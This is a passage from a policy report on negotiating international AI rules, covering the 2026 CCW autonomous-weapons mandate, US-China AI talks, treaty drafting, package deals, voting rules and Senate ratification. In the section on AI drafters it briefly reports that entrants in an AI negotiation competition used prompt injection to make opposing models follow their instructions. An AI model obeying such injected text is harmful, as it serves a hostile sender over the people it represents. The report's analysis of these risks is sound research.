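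These figures probably overstate how many governments the text persuaded. About 130 states had already said they supported some kind of binding agreement, so many of the 76 were endorsing a draft of something they already wanted. They had also endorsed versions that predated the final week's changes. The 44 states behind the working paper included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or the United Kingdom.

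On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The resolution called for "an instrument", which doesn't have to be binding, so the vote shows that most governments wanted to move beyond discussion, but not that 163 of them wanted a treaty.

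### The night in Geneva

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A protocol would bind the states that joined it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within one year.

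The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia opposed new rules more firmly. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records Russia's delegate saying that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. China's delegate supported developing rules within the CCW but asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. European governments also disagreed, with Austria calling for negotiations on a protocol while Britain wanted a new mandate with "broad support" and did not ask for a treaty.

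Løvold (2026) described how the mandate changed during the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, but he gives enough of the successive wording to show the trend.

| When | What governments would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol |
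| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final decision, Saturday morning | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

By Thursday the chair's proposal had become a list of bracketed alternatives. The majority then made several concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", so both were removed. According to delegates in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations.

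Under the final mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and only then will governments decide whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

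### Did the text achieve anything?

In den Bosch argued in September that the rolling text had helped delegates move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. Good evidence supports this. Governments that had been talking since 2014 agreed on a description of the weapons and on a role for human judgement, and Russia and China both welcomed the report. The November mandate is for an instrument, which goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate for elements of one. Russia had wanted only more discussion, so it made a small concession too.

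If the United States or Russia later changes its position, negotiators will already have a draft to work from. The Law of the Sea texts also influenced governments before becoming binding.

But governments could accept wording they disliked because the text would not bind them. Portugal and France both reminded delegates on 3 September that they were not negotiating a treaty, and Portugal gave this as a reason to be flexible. That reason no longer applied once the question was whether to write binding rules.

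A drafter also has little to offer a government that would rather have no binding rule at all. In den Bosch could reword the clause on human control, but he could not offer Russia a gain on another subject in return for accepting a binding rule, because the talks covered only autonomous weapons.

November's events fit this second explanation better. Russia reportedly objected to negotiating at all and to having prohibitions, and a better clause on human judgement would not have resolved either objection. The text probably narrowed differences among governments that were willing to have rules, but it did not get unwilling governments to accept binding ones. After three years of drafting, the legal status of any agreement was as unsettled as it had been in 2023.

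### Should governments stay in the CCW?

In den Bosch defended consensus in his 2025 briefing. He thought it was better to take more time and keep everyone on board than to reach a quick result with little support from the main military powers. Rules on autonomous weapons matter most for the countries that build them. A government that fears Russian drones may not want to give up weapons that Russia keeps.

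Keeping these countries in the talks also makes it easier to learn their objections. The chair could respond to Israel's worry about continuous control because Israel's delegate explained it. If these countries had stayed away, the others might have written a stronger text without learning which parts the absent countries could accept.

But a government that blocks a decision in the CCW risks very little. At the Law of the Sea conference, a government that refused to compromise knew that the others might outvote it. In the CCW talks, the majority could not decide by vote, so it had to choose between a weak mandate and perhaps none, which probably explains why it made most of the concessions.

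The convention may offer a way round this. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, under which a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Seventy parties had already said the rolling text was ready for negotiations. However, some of them might hesitate to call a conference despite American and Russian objections, and the conference could also get stuck if it worked by consensus.

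Governments could also take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, as they did with the test-ban and arms trade treaties. The October vote suggests that it might have enough support to pass, although some of the 163 might not vote for a binding text. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably refuse to join. The treaty could still bind many other countries, perhaps including France and Germany, which make advanced weapons and were willing to negotiate from the rolling text.

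Moving to a forum that votes therefore makes most sense for rules that governments would follow even if their rivals did not. A ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully might qualify, since those governments already accept that such weapons are illegal. Governments would find it harder to agree to limits that put their armies at a disadvantage if their likely opponents did not join. They could also prepare a vote elsewhere while the Geneva talks continue until 2028. This might give Russia and the United States more reason to compromise, but only if they care what is in a treaty they haven't joined.

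## Who could draft a frontier AI agreement, and for which parties?

An agreement on frontier AI would need both the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. As of December 2026, the two governments are discussing AI risks, but they don't appear to be negotiating a treaty or working from a shared draft. If they do, judging from other negotiations, the best drafter would probably be a small team that both of them choose, led by someone from a third country.

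### One agreement, two statements

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks held in September as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

After the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments announced in separate statements that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese statement refers to an "AI Dialogue" meeting "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI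 incidents".

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement doesn't use it. The choice of term would matter in a treaty. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident".

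The governments had agreed to warn each other, but Berkowitz also noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some analysts thought the new working-level contacts could make relations more stable.

### What did the Shenzhen meeting produce?

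Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit that day, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that some parts of the technology were harmful and needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety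 Coordination* (2026) adds that China's account of the bilateral meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasts the two leaders' positions.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first promise covers more, since a drone's choice of one target is a military decision but hardly a major military action. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither promise. On 28 November, Udinmwen wrote that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,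 2026).

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use a shared draft even for their modest plans, because if each government publishes its own version of each promise, they may not find out they disagree until there is an incident.

### What does each party want?

The table gives a rough summary of the parties' interests. The entries are judgements based on what governments and companies have said and done.

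| Party | Main interests | No-deal alternative |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeping its lead; avoiding accidents and attacks that use AI | Its companies keep racing, and export controls slow China |
| China | Access to advanced chips; a say in the rules; control over AI at home | It builds its own chips and spreads its open models abroad |
| Other states with chips, laboratories or large markets | Sales, security and influence over the two powers | They regulate at home and rely on one of the powers for much of their AI |
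| States with none of these | Access to AI; technical help; protection from other countries' accidents | They use the models others sell or give them, and share the risks |
| Companies | Rules that also bind their rivals; protection of trade secrets | National laws, voluntary promises and competition |

The third group is the Netherlands, Taiwan and the European Union, whose governments could make a limit on computing power much easier to enforce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips. Companies also don't want to lose access to the European Union's market.

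China claims Taiwan and would object to its signing an AI agreement as a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and a drafter could define the parties to an AI agreement in a similar way. If Taiwan weren't a party, the United States might have to make promises on behalf of Taiwanese factories it doesn't control.

States without chips or laboratories have the weakest alternatives to an agreement and the least influence over it. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing, coordination and capacity-building. Capacity-building would matter most to poorer countries. China has a head start in offering it, as Roytburg describes the country courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A treaty would eventually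 need many of these weaker states too, because a company could otherwise move its data centres to a country that had not joined.

Companies can't sign a treaty between states, but a drafter would still have to consult them, because they know what their models can do and what a test costs, and they can lobby against ratification. Their interests also differ. A company in the lead may favor a testing rule that smaller rivals can't afford, while one that releases its models openly will worry about any duty to control how people use them.

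The United States and China have kept some of their most valuable bargaining material out of their trade talks. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that their new Board of Trade seems to cover "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI, advanced chips and export controls. The United States tightened its rules on chips again shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. Offering China more of the chips it can already buy might not achieve much, since Bessent says it has ordered few of them.

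### Would an agreement cost the leader its lead?

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that America's lead is also the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Whether an agreement would threaten that lead depends on what it requires.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If both countries stop at the same level of capability, China reaches it six months later and the lead is gone. But if both countries must test each new model for two months before releasing it, the lead stays at six months. A duty to warn each other about incidents needn't affect the lead. So the objection is good against a cap on training but weak against testing or warnings, unless these reveal secrets that help China catch up.

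A leader might accept even a cap if it thought the race was dangerous enough. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Say Washington values winning the race at 100 points, losing it at 0, a catastrophe at −300 and an agreement that both sides keep at 60. It expects to win 80% of the time if there is no catastrophe. If *d* is the chance of a catastrophe, the race is worth:

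80(1 − d) − 300d = 80 − 380d

Washington should then prefer the agreement if *d* is above about 5%. If Beijing assigns the same values but gives itself only a 20% chance of winning, the race is worth at most 20 to it, so it should prefer the agreement even if there is no danger. This may help explain why Xi asks for coordination and Trump resists it, even if Xi is no more worried about safety than Trump is.

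The risk of cheating changes the result. If Washington thinks there is a one-in-three chance that China would cheat undetected and win, the agreement is worth only 40 points to it, and *d* would have to be above about 10%. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly's second article, argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If that is right, a drafter could make the agreement more attractive by improving its verification provisions. A drafter can do much less about a government that thinks the danger is close to zero.

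### Who could hold the pen?

A drafter for these parties should be acceptable to both powers, understand the technology, be able to keep secrets, and ideally have something to offer. The table rates five candidates.

| Drafter | Acceptable to both powers? | Technically competent? | Trusted with secrets? | Able to offer something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third state, such as Singapore | Probably | With outside experts | With some | Very little |
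| UN co-facilitators | Probably not to the United States | With outside experts | Unlikely | Very little |
| A summit host | Depends on the host | With outside experts | Unlikely | Mostly publicity |
| A scientific group | As advisers, probably | Yes | With few | No |
| The two powers jointly | Yes, if they agree to start | Yes | Each keeps its own | Yes |

Secrecy is a bigger problem in AI talks than in most treaty talks. A drafter finds trades by learning what each side needs, and for AI this may mean learning what a government's unreleased models can do or how much it can see of the other side's data centres. Neither power is likely to tell a UN diplomat that. But a drafter doesn't need to know everything. A government can say roughly which part of an inspection clause is unacceptable without revealing what the inspectors would find.

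The UN has the advantage of including nearly every country. But the United States has already objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen makes it hard to imagine him accepting a UN draft with binding limits.

Summit hosts have had mixed results. Britain got both the United States and China to endorse a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain refused. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that US-China agreement has become harder to reach. The host also changes with each summit, whereas a single text may need the same drafter for years.

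Scientists from the two countries find it easier to agree. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, signed a statement proposing "red lines" for AI, such as systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. They spoke only for themselves, so they gave nothing up by signing. A group like this would be more useful for writing technical definitions that diplomats could put into a draft than for drafting the agreement itself.

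Singapore has some experience of bringing the two sides together. In 2025 it hosted researchers from American and Chinese institutions who produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It can also draw on a diplomatic tradition that includes Tommy Koh. But it has nothing like the leverage Carter had at Camp David.

The two powers could instead write the first draft together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank because they hadn't agreed on it. After other governments asked for changes, the Americans and Soviets added a separate article on disarmament talks. They filled in the inspections article in January 1968 and opened the treaty for signature that July.

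The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it while trusting each other no more than the United States and China do now. But both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own. A frontier AI agreement would have to restrict its drafters. France and China also stayed out of the treaty until 1992, and India never joined.

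Joint drafting has another weakness. If both governments must approve every sentence before it enters the text, they are bargaining face to face, and nobody is free to write something neither side has proposed. That is the reason to put a third-country diplomat in charge of the wording, with technical experts from each side. The two governments would still have to make the concessions. Other states could comment on the draft while there was still time to change it.

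### Can an advocate's treaty serve as the single text?

People outside government have already drafted treaties for governments to consider. The most complete draft is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

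The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risks, so it would rule out new models on the scale of today's leading ones. People could keep using existing models. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

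To enforce the limit, the agreement would require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at their full rated speed, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone could hide a cluster that small but would struggle to train a banned model on it.

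After reviewing proposals made since 2023, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a milder, conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Above a computing threshold, developers would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. One difficulty is that the international network of such institutes that governments launched in 2024 did not include China.

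The MIRI draft would make a poor single text, even though neither government wrote it. A drafter following the one-text procedure starts from the parties' interests, but MIRI started from a conclusion about what the world needs. If asked to criticize the draft, Washington would presumably object to its whole purpose, which rewording could not fix. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. A drafter could more easily adjust the proposal from Scholefield and colleagues by changing the threshold or the grounds for a pause, but it is an outline without full treaty articles.

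Nuclear weapons provide a discouraging precedent. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and campaigners wrote a model treaty to abolish them, and Costa Rica circulated it at the UN. The nuclear powers never negotiated from it. In 2017 a conference chaired by a Costa Rican diplomat adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

Still, a drafter could save a lot of time by borrowing from these texts, as the Law of the Sea chairs did from informal groups. MIRI's definitions of chip clusters and its inspection articles could be useful in an agreement with a much higher limit, or one that only required parties to report large training runs. The drafter would be wise to borrow from several proposals and use neutral wording, because governments that saw MIRI's name on a clause might suspect that the rest of its programme would follow.

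### Could an AI system write the draft?

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI drafting, which used a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their views on a political question. The system wrote several possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and picked the one with the best overall support. The participants criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

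This is very close to the one-text procedure. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms. But the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine could beat a professional diplomat. The participants also weren't bargaining. They had no reason to lie about their views, and nobody had to act on the statement they chose.

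Later studies tested situations with more conflict, but with software in place of the negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents reached more deals. Some entrants used prompt injection, putting text in a message to make the other side's model follow the sender's instructions. A government could try the same thing in its comments on a draft.

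Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on foreign-policy scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The models differed in how readily they recommended escalation, and often gave more restrained advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Companies have since replaced all seven with much more capable models, which may have different biases. Even if the newer models write better, that wouldn't show whether they were neutral, and their biases could be harder to detect.

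China would hardly accept a draft written by an American company's AI model, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. Both sides could run an open model, which anyone can download, on their own computers and keep confidential positions off a company's servers. They still couldn't be sure that its developer hadn't trained it to favour one side. The developer would also have an interest in the outcome, because the treaty would regulate its business.

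Governments could avoid most of this by leaving the wording to a human drafter and using AI for narrower jobs. Each delegation could use its own model to look for problems in every draft. The drafter could use a model to search for combinations of changes that suit every party, or to check that the English and Chinese versions mean the same thing. If the two sides' models produced different interpretations of a clause, the drafter would know to ask both governments about it before they signed.

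## Would package deals and consensus work for frontier AI?

A package deal could lead the United States and China to accept terms that each would refuse if offered separately, but one package covering everything would delay the easiest safety measures. Consensus could work among the few states whose participation is essential, whereas a vote could not make either country join. These are inferences, since governments have never negotiated such a package for frontier AI.

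### What could governments trade?

The table lists seven things a package might include, with rough judgements of who would give and who would gain.

| Item | Who would give | Who would gain | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | United States, which would lose leverage | China, and companies that sell chips | Washington tightened its controls in November |
| Access to models and their benefits | Countries with leading companies | Countries without them | Companies mostly decide |
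| Testing before release | Leading companies, through delays | Anyone a dangerous model could harm | Growing pressure in the United States; no shared standard with China |
| Incident warnings | Whichever country has the incident | The countries it warns | The two powers agreed on a channel but have not said what it covers |
| Limits on training | United States, which could lose its lead | China, and anyone worried about a catastrophe | No agreement |
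| Inspection | Both powers, which would reveal secrets | Whichever trusts the other less | No agreement |
| Protection against theft of models | China, if American accusations are true | American companies | Washington accuses a Chinese company, which denies it |

Washington has the most control over chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American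 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies getting round the limits on chip sales by renting computing power in third countries.

Chips may still be worth less in a trade than Washington hopes. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, recounts that the United States cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. Beijing then told customs agents to block the chips and companies to pause their orders. Rented computing power may be more attractive. The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to get a licence, which suggests that some of those companies wanted to rent computing power.

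This points to a trade that neither government appears to have proposed. Washington could license data centres in, say, Malaysia to serve Chinese companies if inspectors could check that nobody used the chips to train models above an agreed size. China would get better chips, the United States would learn more about Chinese training runs, and Malaysia would keep the business. Washington could also cut off access if China broke the agreement, which is impossible with chips already delivered to China. Beijing might refuse to give Washington that power, since it has worked hard to stop depending on American technology.

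Testing would burden the United States less than it would have a year ago. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that one bill in Congress would make companies get approval before releasing advanced models, which would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If audits and approvals are going to delay American companies' releases anyway, those companies would benefit from a treaty that imposed the same delays on Chinese rivals. Neither country should expect too much from the tests, though, because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, evaluators can't yet certify a model as safe.

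Theft of models is harder to bargain over. In July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which here means training it on the outputs of Anthropic's better model, Fable 5. Khalid doubts this because only 15 days passed between Anthropic restoring global access to Fable 5 and Moonshot releasing K3. He adds that the Trump administration had published no proof by mid-September. China could hardly promise to stop without seeming to admit guilt. A drafter could avoid this problem by requiring both countries to act against theft by their own companies, without any statement about the past.

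### The case for linking the issues

The table shows why a package is tempting. The United States would lose most from limits on training, but it would gain from protection against theft. China would lose secrecy through inspections, but it could gain chips. Each might reject the terms that hurt it if they were offered alone, yet accept all the terms together, like the parties in the worked example who rejected each change on its own but would have accepted all three as a package.

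A package is also the best chance for countries with neither chips nor laboratories to get shared models and funding for technical help. The two powers could agree on training limits and inspections without these countries, and would then have little reason to offer them either benefit.

However, a benefit can persuade a country to join only if the country can't get it by staying out. The navigation rules in the Law of the Sea package gave the United States no reason to join, because it could keep them without joining. Members of a frontier AI agreement could withhold chips, rented computing power and incident warnings from outsiders. But they couldn't withhold the main benefit of a limit on training, since a lower risk of catastrophe would protect everyone. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem in their draft treaty. They suggest attracting other countries with security and access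 to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turning to sanctions if that isn't enough.

Linking chips and safety would be practical, at least in Washington, because a drafter might be able to discuss both with the same officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has also been the main American voice on AI talks with China.

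### The case for separate agreements

The two governments have made progress on AI mainly by keeping it separate from their other disputes. In September they agreed on the incident channel despite the accusations about distillation. ABC News reports that they also decided to speed up work on military crisis communications. On the day the chip rule took effect in November, Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect this understanding, according to AsiaOne.

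George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that the two sides may want to start with something fairly easy, because results could build trust. He was talking about farm trade, but the argument applies just as well to incident warnings. However, neither government had to give up much for any of these agreements, so they don't show that a separate agreement could deliver inspections.

Linking issues would have put even these small steps at risk. Khalid describes the planned agenda for the September talks as joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, a proposal for laboratories to police themselves and share threat data, and the complaint about distillation. He thought the complaint was most likely to spoil the meeting. A wider package that included trade would be even more fragile, because the two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Governments should be able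 to warn each other that an AI system is attacking hospitals without first settling a dispute about tariffs.

A country can also stop benefiting from a package after signing it. Suppose China values access to American chips at 20 points and a ban on taking American models at minus 10. It gains 10 points by signing. Two years later, Chinese factories make good chips and the access is worth only 5. China now loses 5 points by staying in, so it will want to renegotiate or leave. The H200 episode suggests that such changes can happen quickly. Rich countries also succeeded in rewriting the seabed mining rules, which shows that even a ban on reservations doesn't stop powerful states from reopening a bargain.

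On balance, governments would do best to agree separately on incident warnings and basic testing, because both powers gain directly from them. They should negotiate chips, training limits, inspections and theft as a package, because each has an obvious loser who needs compensation. This approach would disadvantage poorer countries. At Camp David, separating the two agreements let Egypt recover Sinai while the Palestinians got very little, and countries without AI companies could fare similarly. They could ask for access to models in the agreement on warnings and testing, but that would delay the most urgent measures.

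### Who should be able to block the text?

The table compares three ways of adopting an agreement.

| Decision rule | Speed | Legitimacy | Chance that a necessary state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all UN members | Slow, since any of 193 states can object | High | Low if the text is vague, high if it sets real limits |
| Consensus of the few states able to train frontier models, with others joining later | Fast if the founders want a deal | Low at first | Low among the founders, but other important states may resent the terms |
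| Consensus with a vote in reserve | In between | Fairly high | High if the majority outvotes the United States or China |

Consensus of all UN members would suit a statement of principles, but it would give every government a veto over binding limits. The autonomous weapons talks showed how much a willing majority will concede when a few powerful states refuse to compromise. Large meetings struggle to agree even on voluntary texts. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, officials from 85 countries discussed a non-binding declaration calling for human oversight of weapons. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that neither the US nor China signed it.

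A small founding group would have fewer objections to resolve. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that starts with the United States and China and can add other powerful states. They want to keep it small because the agreement will need frequent changes. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect outsiders' attempts to build superintelligence. That seems right for the next few years, provided the coalition includes the places that make the chips, but it would be less convincing if a non-member learned to make its own advanced chips.

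Small groups can also be slow, because the number of parties matters less than whether they want a deal. According to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against superintelligence, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before concluding the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991.

Keeping the option of voting if consensus fails could stop a state with no AI industry from blocking the text to get concessions on something else. The threat of a vote wouldn't put pressure on the United States or China, because their participation is essential.

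The most promising rule therefore combines consensus with voting. The founders could write the text by consensus, then let other states comment and propose changes before adoption. Adoption would require a two-thirds majority that includes both powers. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a comparable rule for tightening its controls. If consensus fails, two thirds of the parties can decide, but only with a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. India and the European Union might object to giving two countries a formal veto. But those two would have a veto in practice anyway, and this rule would at least prevent any other country from having one.

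The decision rule would still matter after adoption, because limits on training go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed computing thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed threshold becomes weaker. One proposal would have the parties review the threshold every year, and other researchers have suggested changing it as often as every couple of months. If each change needed consensus, any country that had found a way to train powerful models below the threshold could block it.

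### Why can't a majority bind a state that refuses?

As with the test-ban and arms trade treaties, the UN General Assembly could adopt an AI treaty over a state's objection but couldn't make that state join. The UN Security Council can bind states without their agreement, but the United States and China both have a veto there.

Other governments could still use trade restrictions to penalize refusal. The European Union could close its market to models not tested to the treaty's standard, and the Netherlands could restrict exports of chip-making machines. Both measures would also hurt the economies of those imposing them, and the United States or China could retaliate. Such pressure might persuade a company to cooperate with testing, but it probably wouldn't make a great power stop training models that it considers vital to its security.

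The test-ban treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, shows the danger of requiring too many ratifications. A frontier AI treaty could instead require ratification only by the United States, China and perhaps one or two others. That would protect each power from being bound while its rival was not, without letting dozens of governments delay the treaty.

### What would the US Senate add?

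The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. A drafter who satisfies the president may therefore still fail, as happened with the Law of the Sea Convention after 1994.

In September 2026, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate an agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models, with technical means of verification (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause, and all 17 were Democrats (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). They account for about a quarter of the votes a treaty would need, and many of the rest would have to come from Republicans. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that month that talks between the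 parties on a domestic law had stalled.

A domestic law could make a treaty easier to approve. Hashim and colleagues describe a draft bill in the House of Representatives, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The bill has one Republican sponsor so far. If Congress passed a similar law, American companies would already face limits that a treaty could extend to China. The European Union was in this position when it negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty.

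The president could also avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses. In 1972 Richard Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate and asked both houses to approve a five-year freeze on missile launchers negotiated in the same talks. Drafters of an AI agreement could similarly put long-term duties in a treaty and short-term limits in an executive agreement. A later president could easily abandon the executive agreement, but could also withdraw from the treaty without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

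Frequent updates would be a problem for the Senate. Reagan objected that the seabed mining rules could change without the Senate's approval, and senators would probably raise the same objection to a computing threshold that an international body could lower. One solution would be to set an upper and a lower limit for the threshold in the treaty. Officials could then move the threshold within that range, which the Senate would have approved in advance.

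### How should a party be able to leave?

States are more likely to join an agreement that they can leave, but easy exit makes members' promises less reliable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies this problem for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed the agreement but some weaker states have not.

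Past treaties have handled withdrawal in different ways:

| Treaty | Notice required | Must a state give a reason? | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | No | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | Yes | North Korea, though many states don't accept its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | Yes | United States, 2002 |
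| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | No | United States, twice |

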